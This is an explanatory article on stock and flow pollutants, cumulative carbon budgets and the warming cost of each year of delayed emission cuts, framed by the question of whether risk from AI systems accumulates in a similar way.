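# Cumulative carbon budgets, the cost of delay, and whether AI risk accumulates in the same way

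## What is the difference between damage from a stock and damage from a flow?

A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping global warming below a chosen level with a stated probability. Climate scientists can calculate one because the warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted. A year of postponed emission cuts therefore adds warming that later cuts do not undo. Governments and companies can also put safeguards on powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems early or late, and the effect of delay depends on whether the danger builds up in the meantime. If it builds up as carbon dioxide does, each year without safeguards adds danger that later safeguards do not remove. If it depends mainly on what developers and users are doing at the time, late safeguards could work about as well as early ones once they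 are in place, though they would not undo the harm already done.

If someone waits ten minutes before switching off a loud radio, they hear ten more minutes of noise, and then the room is quiet. Waiting ten minutes to turn off a bath tap adds ten minutes' worth of water to the tub, which stays there as long as the plug is in.

The water in a bathtub is a stock, a quantity that has built up and persists. The water coming out of the tap is a flow, a quantity per unit of time, such as litres per minute or tonnes per year. Decay is the loss of stock that happens without anyone doing anything, as when water runs out through an open drain or a pesticide breaks down in the soil. Even after someone turns the tap down, the water level keeps rising as long as water comes in faster than it drains. John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used this point to explain climate change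 in an MIT News article.

Environmental economists also sort pollutants into stocks and flows. *The Sustainability Standard*, a chapter of the textbook *Economics and the Environment*, classifies the pesticide DDT as a stock pollutant. People still carry DDT residues in their body fat, decades after the United States banned it. Some nuclear waste, another stock pollutant, stays toxic for tens of thousands of years. Smog and noise are flow pollutants, which do their damage quickly and then disperse or turn into something harmless.

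The economics of stock pollution dates from the early 1970s. Economists had long treated pollution as a harm that polluters impose on other people without paying for it, and a handful of new papers began to model how it builds up over time. Plourde (1970), in *A Simple Model of Waste Disposal*, was among the first. Keeler, Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Optimal Control of Pollution*, described a pollutant as the conceptual opposite of capital. Building a factory uses up resources that people could have consumed, and the factory is useful once it stands, whereas DDT is useful while farmers are spraying it and harmful once it has accumulated.

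### The stock equation

One line of arithmetic covers both the bath and the radio:

change in stock = inflow − (decay rate × stock)

The inflow is the amount people add during a period, such as a year. The decay rate is the share of the stock that disappears in that year, between 0 and 1. The outflow is the decay rate times the stock, so a larger stock loses more each year.

*Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 1998) models the stock of a pollutant as Sₜ = (1 − δ)Sₜ₋₁ + qₜ, where S is the stock, q is the year's inflow, and δ is the fraction of the previous year's stock that decays. If δ is 0, everything ever added remains, and if δ is 1, the stock is only this year's inflow, which is the ordinary flow case. Stock and flow pollution are therefore two ends of one scale, and most real pollutants lie between them.

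Suppose a factory puts 10 units of waste a year into a lake. Its owners could stop after ten years, but they stop after fifteen instead. If the waste never decays, the lake ends up with 150 units instead of 100, and the extra 50 are still there a century later.

If half the stock decays each year, the lake never holds more than 20 units, however long the factory runs, because at that level the yearly loss equals the yearly inflow of 10 units. When the owners stop after fifteen years, the lake holds almost exactly 20 units. If they had stopped on time, it would have held 0.6 by then. The excess of 19.4 units halves every year. The table shows how much of the excess remains, with a decay rate of 8% added as a middle case.

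| Years since the late stop | No decay | 8% decays each year | 50% decays each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 42.6 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 39.2 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 50 | 28.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 18.5 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.7 | 0 |

The middle column is close to a real case. Potato growers on eastern Long Island, New York, used the pesticide aldicarb from 1975 until August 1979, when residues turned up in well water and a ban followed. Later tests found more than 2,000 wells above the state's health limit of 7 parts per billion. Conrad and Olson (1990), in *The Economics of a Stock Pollutant*, fitted the stock equation to a decade of well measurements. They put the decay rate at 7.9% or 6.8% a year, depending on how they handled one odd reading. At those rates, half the aldicarb would disappear in roughly eight to ten years. After only five seasons of use, they expected the average concentration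 in the contaminated wells to stay above the limit until 1996, about seventeen years after the ban.

Conrad and Olson's estimates also show that when a stock decays slowly, only a small inflow will keep it low. Under a steady inflow, the stock approaches a ceiling equal to the inflow divided by the decay rate. At the recommended dose of 3.36 kilograms per hectare, that ceiling is about 80 parts per billion. To hold the water at 7 parts per billion, growers would have had to cut the dose to 0.295 kilograms per hectare, which they thought was unlikely to control the Colorado potato beetle.

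Economists usually give later harm less weight than present harm. If a unit does the same damage in every year it exists, its discounted lifetime damage is (1 + r)/(r + δ) times its first-year damage, where r is the yearly discount rate and δ is the yearly decay rate. At a discount rate of 5%, that multiple is 21 for a unit that never decays, about eight for one that decays at 8% a year, and less than two for one that decays at 50% a year.

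### When delay is permanently costly

Delay means postponing protective action. It leaves a permanent cost under three conditions:

1. The stock persists.
2. The damage depends on the level of the stock.
3. Removing the stock is slow or expensive.

Newell and Pizer identify persistence as the common feature of carbon dioxide, hazardous waste, pesticides in groundwater and the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. But whether a pollutant counts as persistent depends on the period being considered. Keeler and colleagues thought that air pollution could conveniently be treated as a flow problem, while Phaneuf and Requate (2023), in *Accumulating Pollutants*, include sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides among the pollutants that accumulate. They can both be right, because dirty air may build up over several still days and yet be a flow to someone planning for the next thirty years. Similarly,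 the warming from carbon dioxide hardly fades over a human lifetime, whereas methane breaks down within decades. Adding up all past emissions is therefore a poor guide for short-lived climate pollutants, as *Cumulative emissions accounting of greenhouse gases due to path independence* (2020) also notes.

Even when a stock persists, each addition to it may do a different amount of damage. Newell and Pizer, like Conrad and Olson, assume that damage rises with the square of the stock. In the lake without decay, the 50 units from the delay would then do five times as much damage on top of the first 100 as they would in clean water (150² − 100² is 12,500, and 50² is 2,500). Damage can also level off. Keeler and colleagues mention litter, where each further bottle may spoil the view less than the one before. Five more years of littering may change little on a beach that is already filthy, and the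 loss could have been prevented only while the beach was still clean.

The case against delay is weaker when pollution can be removed cheaply, because a late start then does little harm beyond the cost of cleaning up. Keeler and colleagues built one model in which society can pay for cleanup. They assumed, for illustration, that a tenth of the pollution decays each year and that each unit of economic output spent on cleaning removes ten units of pollution. With no cleaning, pollution settles at 4,561 units. With 7% of output going to cleaning, it settles at 1,230, and people are slightly better off overall.

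Their other model, which uses DDT as its example, has no clean-up, so the stock can fall only through natural decay. The level at which society should stop adding to the stock depends largely on the decay rate, and is lower when decay is slower. DDT decays so slowly that they thought an outright ban might not be far from the best policy. A ban is less likely to be worth its cost for a pollutant that breaks down faster, and they warned that "overreaction is a significant danger" in many situations.

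### The stopping test

You can often place an activity on the scale between stock and flow by asking how much harm it would still cause next year, and in fifty years, if it stopped today.

No noise remains one year or fifty years after its source stops. With long-lived nuclear waste that has no safe place to go, nearly as much remains at both dates as now. Aldicarb shows why the test needs both dates, because after one year alone the contamination would look permanent. At a decay rate of 8% a year, 92% of it is still in the water one year after spraying ends, but less than 2% is there after fifty years.

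Matthew Edel, an economist at MIT, had made a similar distinction in 1970, which Keeler and colleagues quote in a footnote. He used "contamination" for cases where new damage occurs only while the activity continues, and "overdurability" for damage from something that remains after people stop using it and that they can remove only at high cost.

The test counts only harm still to come, so a low score doesn't show that delay is harmless. A flow can do irreversible harm while it lasts. For example, five more years of smog mean five more years of deaths from smog. A low score means that the harm from delay is limited to what happens during the delay, and that protective action will work at close to full strength whenever it comes. With a persistent stock, delay also causes harm that continues after people act.

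### Delay and slowdown

The word "delay" is ambiguous in discussions of AI. In everyday speech, to "delay AI" is to make it arrive later, as when a company trains its next system a year later than it could have. That is a slowdown, a deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development, and a pause is the extreme case. Delay in the sense above is nearly the opposite, because the safeguards arrive later, as when a government waits three years before requiring safety tests.

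Climate policy seldom has this problem, because cutting emissions is the protective action, so delay clearly means postponing the cuts. In AI, developers can adopt some safeguards, such as testing or better security, without slowing down. A slowdown may also be a safeguard if developers use the extra time to make systems safer, and postponing it would then delay protection. But people disagree about whether a slowdown does protect anyone, so an argument against delaying safeguards doesn't by itself support slowing down.

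### Four terms from AI

An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its developers train it by adjusting it over a very large number of examples until its outputs are good enough, rather than writing its rules by hand.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them, and they largely determine what the model can do. They are stored as files, so anyone with the files and suitable chips can run the model. Some developers publish the weights. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that this gives start-ups, researchers and smaller governments advanced capabilities without the expense of developing their own.

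Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model. It depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and each training run costs money and uses electricity.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods of training and running models. It lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute, or greater ability with the same compute. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* names better algorithms as one of three drivers of recent advances, alongside more compute and larger, higher-quality datasets. Methods and chips age differently in the stock equation, because a chip wears out or becomes obsolete within years, while a published method can stay in use for as long as anyone finds it useful.

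## Why does warming depend on all the carbon dioxide ever emitted?

If carbon dioxide emissions stopped, the warming they caused would hardly fade, even though the amount of the gas in the air would fall. Plants, soils and the ocean absorb about half of what people emit, and they would go on absorbing carbon dioxide for a long time after emissions ended. That would lower the temperature, but the ocean would also absorb less and less heat, which would have a warming effect. The two effects nearly cancel, so the temperature behaves like a stock with a decay rate close to zero.

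### The four papers of 2009

Climate scientists used to ask mainly how much the planet would warm at a given concentration of carbon dioxide. In 2009, four papers related warming directly to the total amount emitted, which soon gave governments a new way to think about targets.

Myles Allen of the University of Oxford and his colleagues ran simple models of the climate and the carbon cycle (the movement of carbon between air, land and sea), constrained by observations and by projections from more detailed models. Across a broad range of emission pathways, peak warming depended on the total emitted and hardly at all on when people emitted it or how high emissions rose in any one year. Emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon (3.67 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide) would most likely cause 2 °C of warming, with a 5–95% range of 1.3 to 3.9 °C. People had already emitted about half that amount.

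*The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions* (2009), a paper led by Damon Matthews, generalised three results from earlier modelling. The warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide does not depend on how much is already in the air. The total that people can emit before the climate stabilises does not depend on when they emit it. The warming from a single burst of carbon dioxide stays roughly constant for decades to centuries. Together, these results imply that warming divided by total emissions is nearly constant.

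In *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C* (2009), Meinshausen and colleagues estimated the odds of passing 2 °C. They used MAGICC, a simplified climate model that runs fast enough to try many settings. They varied 82 of its parameters, drew 600 combinations that fitted past temperatures and ocean heat, and paired each with one of ten versions of the carbon cycle, then ran the model on almost 1,000 emission scenarios. If people emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2049, the chance of exceeding 2 °C was 25%, and at 1,440 billion tonnes it was 50%.

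Those odds depend on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. When Meinshausen and colleagues used other published estimates of sensitivity, the chance of exceeding 2 °C with the smaller budget ranged from 10% to 42%. Total emissions up to mid-century were a more reliable indicator of peak warming than emissions in 2020 alone.

Zickfeld, Eby and colleagues (2009), in *Setting cumulative emissions targets to reduce the risk of dangerous climate change*, used a model from the University of Victoria in Canada to work backwards from a temperature target to the emissions that would meet it. For at least a 66% chance of stabilising warming at 2 °C, their middle estimate was that people could emit 590 billion tonnes of carbon between 2000 and 2500 (about 2,160 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide), with a range of 200 to 950 billion tonnes of carbon. For a 90% chance,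 the middle estimate fell to 170 billion tonnes of carbon, with a range of −220 to 700. A negative budget means that people had already emitted too much by 2000 and would have to remove some of it from the air. As in the other papers, the budget did not depend on how emissions were spread over time.

These budgets cover different periods and different gases. Meinshausen and colleagues compared their result with that of Allen's team, which considered only carbon dioxide. In the Allen scenarios with a most likely warming of 2 °C, people emit 1,550 to 1,950 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2000 to 2049. Meinshausen's figure for even odds is lower, at least partly because it leaves room for warming from methane and other gases.

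The four papers are also less independent than they look, because Allen and Malte Meinshausen co-authored each other's papers and Matthews co-authored Zickfeld's. But the teams used several different models, and later researchers found the same relation in much more detailed models and in the historical record.

### The slope of the line

The transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE) is the warming per unit of carbon dioxide emitted in total. "Transient" means that scientists calculate it while emissions continue, before the deep ocean has caught up. It turns a total into a temperature in one step:

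warming from carbon dioxide ≈ TCRE × total emissions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives a best estimate of 1.65 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon emitted. Its likely range, which has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, is 1.0 to 2.3 °C. Per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the best estimate is 0.45 °C and the likely range is 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

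At the best estimate of warming per tonne, people would cause 2 °C of warming by emitting about 1,210 billion tonnes of carbon, counted from the start of industrialisation. Across the likely range, that total could be as low as 870 billion tonnes or as high as 2,000 billion. So scientists are much surer that warming rises with total emissions than they are of how much warming each tonne causes.

Nobody can observe the TCRE directly, because methane, other gases and airborne particles have also changed the temperature, and the thermometer record mixes their effects with those of carbon dioxide. *TCRE and ZEC Assessment Workshop* (Jones, Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the TCRE from an "effective" TCRE that includes the effects of these other pollutants. The effective TCRE can be observed, but it depends on the mix of pollutants, so it is a less reliable guide to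 the future.

### Why the line is nearly straight

The TCRE is the warming per tonne of carbon that has built up in the air, multiplied by the share of all emitted carbon that is still there.

The heat-trapping effect of carbon dioxide grows with the logarithm of its concentration, so going from the pre-industrial level to twice that level traps as much extra heat as going from twice to four times. At double the pre-industrial concentration, one more tonne in the air traps only half as much extra heat as it would have at the pre-industrial level. If nothing else changed, each tonne would cause less warming than the one before.

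The ocean straightens the relationship between cumulative emissions and warming because it absorbs both heat and carbon less efficiently as the planet warms. More of the trapped heat then warms the surface, and more of the carbon stays in the air. *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models* (2024) also describes this compensation.

Each added tonne of carbon dioxide traps less heat, but the ocean's heat uptake also weakens, which helps keep warming nearly proportional to total emissions. A common short explanation leaves out the ocean's heat uptake and relies on a growing share of emissions staying in the air, but that share doesn't always grow. Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025), in *flat10MIP*, ran climate models with constant emissions, and the share of each year's emissions that stayed in the air fell over time, to between 45% and 55% after a century. The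 stock equation explains this fall. With constant emissions, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air keeps growing, so the land and ocean absorb more each year, even if they become somewhat less efficient at it. Warming in those models still rose almost in proportion to total emissions, so the ocean's weakening heat uptake must have offset more of the decline in heat trapped per tonne.

### Why the path hardly matters

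You could read a carbon budget off a curve as well as a straight line, as long as warming depended only on total emissions and not on how quickly people reached that total. MacDougall (2017), in *The oceanic origin of path-independent carbon budgets*, argues that this independence from the rate of emission matters more for policy than the straight line does, and tries to explain it.

He first ran the University of Victoria model with its carbon cycle disconnected, so everything emitted stayed in the air. When carbon dioxide rose by 5 parts per million a year, the budget for 2 °C was 17% larger than when it rose by 2 parts per million a year. With the carbon cycle connected again, the difference shrank to 0.3%, because the way the planet absorbs carbon cancelled almost all of the effect of the faster rise.

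Suppose two worlds reach the same concentration of carbon dioxide, one quickly and one slowly. In the fast world the ocean has had less time to absorb carbon, so people have emitted less in total. The ocean there is also absorbing heat more efficiently, so the surface has warmed less. Total emissions and warming are lower by nearly the same proportion, so warming divided by total emissions, the TCRE, is almost the same in both worlds.

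MacDougall reproduced this in a simple model in which heat and carbon both diffuse down into the ocean. If b is the yearly rise in carbon dioxide, the term for carbon stored in the ocean is proportional to 1/√b, and the term for ocean heat uptake is proportional to √b. The TCRE depends on the sum of the two. If both terms equal 1 at some value of b, doubling b changes them to 0.71 and 1.41, and their sum rises by 6%, from 2 to 2.12. The TCRE changes by less than that because the formula also contains terms that don't depend on b.

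The cancellation is exact when carbon divides between the air and the ocean in the same ratio as the extra trapped heat divides between space and the ocean. MacDougall found no fundamental reason for the two ratios to be so close and called it a coincidence unique to carbon dioxide. About 99% of methane and 80% of nitrous oxide is in the atmosphere, with little in the ocean, so he expected no such balance for them.

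However, a weakness of his model is that it assumes the land absorbs a fixed share of emissions, and its temperatures stop following total emissions when the growth of carbon dioxide slows at the end of a scenario. Emissions would be nearing net zero by then, so the case for a stable temperature afterwards has to rest on other evidence.

### What happens when emissions stop

Net zero is when people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. Any further warming or cooling after that is called the zero emissions commitment. After emissions stop, the land and ocean keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the planet. But the ocean also absorbs less heat as it warms toward the surface temperature, which lets the surface warm further.

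People often call the second effect warming "in the pipeline", which causes confusion. If the concentration of carbon dioxide stayed at today's level, the planet would keep warming for centuries. But people would have to go on emitting to keep it there, because the land and ocean would otherwise draw it down. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (2023) warns against confusing constant concentration with zero emissions.

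The same review describes the largest comparison of models on this question, which included 18 models. In each one, emissions continued until they totalled 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, then dropped to zero overnight. Fifty years later, the temperature had changed by between −0.36 and +0.29 °C, depending on the model. The IPCC's best estimate is no change, and it judged that the change after 50 years was likely to be smaller than 0.3 °C in either direction, or about 15% of the warming up to that point. When emissions instead rose and fell gradually, the models ended at roughly the same temperature, but much of the adjustment had already happened by the time emissions reached zero.

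### The flat10MIP experiments

In those comparisons, the modellers made the concentration of carbon dioxide rise by 1% a year and then calculated what emissions would have caused that. The calculated emissions differed from model to model and grew from about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year to between 16 and 22 billion. Actual emissions, by contrast, were about 11 billion tonnes in 2023 and have been fairly flat for a decade.

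Sanderson and colleagues fixed the emissions instead. They gave ten climate models, nine of them detailed simulations of the whole Earth system, 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century. Two further experiments branch off in year 100. In one, emissions stop at once. In the other, they decline steadily to zero, and people then remove carbon until they have taken out all they had emitted.

| Experiment | Yearly emissions (billion tonnes of carbon) | Running total (billion tonnes of carbon) | Result across the detailed models |
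|---|---|---|---|
| Constant emissions | 10 | 1,000 in year 100 | 1.1 to 2.4 °C of warming by year 100 |
| Sudden stop | 10, then 0 from year 100 | Stays at 1,000 | Temperature roughly stable while carbon dioxide falls |
| Removal | Falls from 10 in year 100 to −10 in year 200, then stays at −10 | Peaks at 1,250 in year 150, back to 0 in year 300 | 0.7 °C below to 0.5 °C above the pre-industrial temperature in year 300 |

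With constant emissions, warming after 1,000 billion tonnes was on average 0.12 °C less than in the older experiment. After emissions suddenly stopped, the temperature also changed about 30% less, whether it rose or fell. In the older experiment, most of the emissions come late, so the ocean and land are further from balance when emissions stop. When Sanderson and colleagues added the warming before the stop to the change over the next 90 years, total warming in the two designs differed by only 0.05 °C on average.

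The removal experiment is a harder test because a relation that holds while people add carbon might not hold when they remove it. Temperature broadly followed the running total back down, with a spread of about 10% of the TCRE either way. Warming peaked before net zero in most models, well before in several, and after it in the others. By year 300 the total was back to zero, but between 120 and 220 billion tonnes of carbon remained in the ocean, and some models were still warmer than at the start while others were cooler. Two of the three simple models that the IPCC uses cooled more during removal than any of the detailed models did, so forecasts from simple models may overstate how fully removal can undo warming.

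### Splitting the commitment into its parts

*Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* (2026), a preprint also led by Benjamin Sanderson, supports the view that the commitment is near zero because two large changes cancel after emissions stop. The team fitted a simple model of heat and carbon to the ten flat10MIP models. Fifty years after emissions stopped, warming that the ocean had delayed had added about 0.2 °C on average, and the uptake of carbon dioxide by land and ocean had taken away about 0.2 °C.

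The models disagree more than twice as much about the heat term as about the carbon term. The carbon term was larger in eight of the ten models, so the planet cooled slightly in those, and it warmed in the other two. The carbon term also limits the effect of underestimating how much warming remains. If the warming so far were 10% less of the eventual total than the models assume, about 0.5 °C more warming would follow at a fixed concentration, but the change 50 years after net zero would shift by only about 0.05 °C.

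After a reviewer queried one setting, the team found they had allowed it too narrow a range. They widened the range and refitted every model, and the cancellation still held on average. The results for single models are much less reliable. For one French model, the fit gave 0.19 °C of warming, while the model itself had cooled by 0.06 °C.

The deep ocean takes much longer than fifty years to adjust. In *Multi-century cooling after net-zero greenhouse gas emissions* (July 2026), Nathaniel Tarshish of Harvard University and his colleagues estimate that global temperature would fall by at least 0.6 °C over the centuries after net zero, provided the world reaches it this century and stays there. In an earlier version, *Cooling after net zero*, they traced the disagreement among models to how far the carbon cycle and the ocean's heat are from balance. After narrowing the estimates of both with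 several lines of evidence, they were more than 95% confident that temperature would fall.

That result is consistent with a commitment near zero because it assumes net zero for all greenhouse gases. The Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026) explains that the warming from short-lived gases such as methane fades after net zero. The cooling is also stronger if people remove extra carbon dioxide to offset the methane and nitrous oxide they still emit. Reaching net zero for carbon dioxide alone would hold the temperature roughly steady.

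### Where proportionality may fail

The cancellation comes from processes that run at different speeds, so it may not hold at every temperature. *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations* (Gibbs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares simulations in which emissions stop at several levels of warming. Up to 2 °C, the models stayed close to the temperature they had reached when emissions stopped. Above that, they diverged, and most kept warming. These results are preliminary. Jones and colleagues report that in a model from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, the cooling after emissions stop gets stronger at higher levels of warming. They recommend that scientists always state the level of warming when they quote a zero emissions commitment, because the commitment can change with warming.

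The straight-line relationship also depends on how much carbon the land absorbs. Extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow, so forests and soils have absorbed part of what people emit. Warming works against this by drying out vegetation and speeding up the decay of organic matter in soil. In the flat10MIP runs, the land kept absorbing carbon throughout in some models, while in others it levelled off or began to release carbon. If the land stops absorbing carbon, more of each tonne emitted stays in the air, and the line could bend upwards.

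Permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, could also increase the warming for each tonne of carbon that people emit, because thawing releases carbon that isn't counted as a human emission. A ScienceBlog account of two recent studies puts emissions from thaw at about 5% of all the carbon that people would have to remove to stabilise the climate in the most optimistic scenario, and at more than 30% in the worst. Many models leave permafrost out or treat it crudely, so agreement among them is weak evidence about this risk.

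Few detailed models have run for long enough to show what happens over long timescales. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* cites individual simulations in which the planet cooled for about a century after emissions stopped and then began to warm again. The IPCC made no assessment beyond 50 years. Tarshish and colleagues argue that the planet would cool over that longer period, but their argument concerns all greenhouse gases together rather than carbon dioxide alone.

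The proportionality is therefore best supported for warming up to about 2 °C and over decades. Within those limits, the errors are a few tenths of a degree, smaller than the uncertainty in the TCRE itself.

### Irreversible and unavoidable

The 2009 result supports the claim that warming is irreversible, with one qualification. It contradicts the conclusion people sometimes draw from that claim, that further warming is unavoidable.

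If people stopped emitting after 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, the best estimate is that about 1.65 °C of warming would remain for a very long time. They could reverse it only by taking carbon out of the air. In the flat10MIP experiment, that took a century of removing about as much carbon each year as people now emit. But the carbon already emitted would cause almost no further warming. Another 500 billion tonnes would add about 0.8 °C, but only if people emitted them. *Cumulative carbon as a policy framework for achieving climate stabilization* likewise equates the warming at the time emissions stop with the approximate long-term warming.

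Sea level is different, because much of its future rise is already unavoidable. Ice sheets and the deep ocean respond slowly, so they will keep adjusting to past warming even if the surface temperature never rises again. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* gives an expected rise of about 0.6 metres for each degree of warming after 100 years, 4 metres after 2,000 years and 7 metres after 10,000.

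## What does each year of delay cost, and is it the same for every gas?

After a year of delay, people must cut emissions faster to stay within the same temperature limit. If they cut no faster than they would have without the delay, the planet ends up warmer. Thomas Stocker, a climate physicist at the University of Bern, calculated both effects in 2013. *The closing door of climate targets* (Stocker, 2013) covers the faster cuts, and a paper he wrote with Myles Allen covers the extra warming.

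Both calculations use the same simple path. Suppose people emit E tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and emissions then fall smoothly by a constant fraction s each year. They never quite reach zero, but they add up to a finite total, E/s. If s is 4% a year, for example, all future emissions together equal 25 years at the starting rate. Warming is proportional to total emissions, with the TCRE as the slope, so

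peak warming = TCRE × (past emissions + E/s)

### Keeping the limit and cutting faster

With the limit fixed, all future emissions have to fit into the remaining carbon budget, the part still unspent at a given date. Setting E/s equal to that budget gives

required yearly cut = E ÷ remaining budget

The Global Carbon Project, an international team of scientists, adds up the world's emissions every year. Its *Key Targets 2025* (2025) puts the remaining budget for 2 °C at 1,055 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from January 2026. That amount gives a 50% chance of staying below the limit, according to *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026). People emit about 43 billion tonnes a year, so if cuts began at once, emissions would have to fall by about 4.1% a year (43 ÷ 1,055) to stay within the budget.

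The table shows how that figure changes if the cuts start later. The last column assumes that emissions grow by 2% a year until then, roughly as they did when Stocker was writing.

| Cuts begin in January | Budget left after flat emissions (billion tonnes) | Required yearly cut | Years to reach zero in a straight line | Required yearly cut after 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,055 | 4.1% | 49 | 4.1% |
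| 2031 | 840 | 5.1% | 39 | 5.7% |
| 2036 | 625 | 6.9% | 29 | 9.1% |
| 2041 | 410 | 10.5% | 19 | 19% |

Each year of delay raises the required annual cut in emissions by more than the year before. In January 2026 the budget equalled 24.5 years of current emissions, and each year of flat emissions uses up one of those years. The required cut is 1 divided by the number of years left, so the first year of delay raises it by less than 0.2 percentage points and the sixteenth by 1.2.

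Stocker assumed that countries could not afford to cut emissions by more than about 5% a year, according to Live Science's *Global Warming Action Must Happen Soon*. If he was right, limiting warming to 2 °C becomes impossible after about four and a half years of flat emissions, in mid-2030. But the 5% comes from economic modelling and is much less certain than the arithmetic. Global emissions have never fallen at anything like that rate for decades on end.

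Even the 4.1% cut is demanding, because it means emitting about 1.8 billion tonnes less in the first year. The Global Carbon Project compares a yearly cut of 1.7 billion tonnes to the fall in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic shut down much of the world economy.

Total emissions also depend on how the cuts are spread over time. If emissions fell by 1.7 billion tonnes every year, they would reach zero around 2050, and the total would be small enough to hold warming to about 1.7 °C. If they fell by 4.1% a year instead, the first cut would be similar, but after 25 years emissions would still be more than a third of today's. When emissions fall in a straight line to zero, each year of delay shortens the time available for the cuts by two years, because they start a year later and must finish a year sooner to keep the same total.

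Stocker's earlier figures were lower. In *Forks in the Road*, a post on the website Skeptical Science, Sarah (2013) read from his chart that staying below 2 °C required emissions to fall by 2.5% a year from 2013, 3.2% from 2020 or 6.4% from 2032. In *Implications of Climate Science for Negotiators*, Stocker (2015) gave 4.4% a year for cuts starting immediately and more than 25% after a 15-year delay.

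Two years of emissions cannot explain a jump from 2.5% to 4.4%. The 2015 paper gives two budgets, 455 billion tonnes of carbon if only carbon dioxide is counted and 245 billion if the budget also leaves room for warming from methane and nitrous oxide. Dividing annual emissions at the time by the smaller budget gives a rate close to 4.4%, while using the larger one gives a rate close to Stocker's earlier 2.5%.

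The newest numbers hardly change the result for today. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, puts the remaining budget for 2 °C at 1,035 billion tonnes and 2026 emissions at 43.3 billion tonnes, so the required cut is 4.2% a year. The budget shrank by less than a year's emissions because scientists also revise their estimate of it.

### Keeping the pace and accepting more warming

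The other measure holds s fixed and lets the temperature rise. One more year of emissions adds E to the past total. If emissions are also growing at a rate r, the later decline starts from a higher level, so every year of that decline is larger by the same percentage. This adds a further r × E/s. Multiplying both by the TCRE gives

extra peak warming per year of delay = TCRE × E × (1 + r/s)

Allen and Stocker called the warming added by each year of delay the mitigation delay sensitivity. They assumed a TCRE of 2 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. People had emitted about 540 billion tonnes by the end of 2010 and were adding about 10 billion a year. Emissions were growing by 1.8–1.9% a year, and would have to fall by 2.4% a year to hold warming from carbon dioxide to 2 °C. Each year of delay would then add almost 0.04 °C.

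That is almost 2% of 2 °C, the same percentage by which emissions were growing each year. The two match because when emissions have grown by a steady percentage for a long time, their running total grows by that percentage too. Each year of delay therefore raises both the running total and E/s by almost 2%, so peak warming also rises by almost 2%, whatever the TCRE is.

If the climate responds less strongly to carbon dioxide, peak warming starts from a lower level, but each year of delay still raises it by the same percentage. This counters the argument, made by some commentators around 2013, that carbon dioxide cuts were less urgent because scientists had just lowered their estimates of the response. Pidcock (2013), in *No time for delay in cutting greenhouse gas emissions, say IPCC scientists*, quotes the scientists' example that the effort needed to hold warming to 2 °C if begun in 2010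 would let it peak at 2.2 °C if begun in 2015.

### Why a year of delay now adds less warming

Emissions are higher today than in 2013 but are growing much more slowly. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), total emissions from fossil fuels and land use grew by an average of 0.3% a year between 2016 and 2025, compared with 1.7% in the decade before. With 0.3% growth and the IPCC's best estimate of the TCRE, the same formula gives about 0.02 °C for each year of delay.

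| | 2013 calculation | Calculation for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TCRE (°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Emissions (billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year) | 37 | 43 |
| Warming from one year's emissions (°C) | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Growth in emissions, r | 1.8–1.9% | 0.3% |
| Later yearly cut, s | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Multiplier, 1 + r/s | 1.8 | 1.07 |
| Extra peak warming per year of delay (°C) | almost 0.04 | about 0.02 |

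A year's emissions cause about as much warming now as in 2013, because the lower TCRE offsets the higher emissions. Nearly all of the fall in warming per year of delay therefore comes from the multiplier. In 2013, waiting a year added a year of emissions and also noticeably raised the level from which emissions would start to decline. Waiting a year now still adds a year of emissions but barely raises that starting level.

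The warming from a year's delay ranges from 0.012 to 0.029 °C across the likely range of the TCRE. It also depends on the assumed growth rate of emissions, and 2026 is a poor year to judge that by. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports a projected fall of 0.4% in fossil emissions, mostly because the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut oil use. Total emissions still rose to a record because of peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia during a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

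Setting r to the 2026 change in fossil emissions would give 0.017 °C per year of delay, and setting it to the change in total emissions would give 0.025 °C. The ten-year average is the better guide because r represents the emissions trend during the delay. Carbon Brief reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions growth that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, which suggests that the slower growth has a lasting cause.

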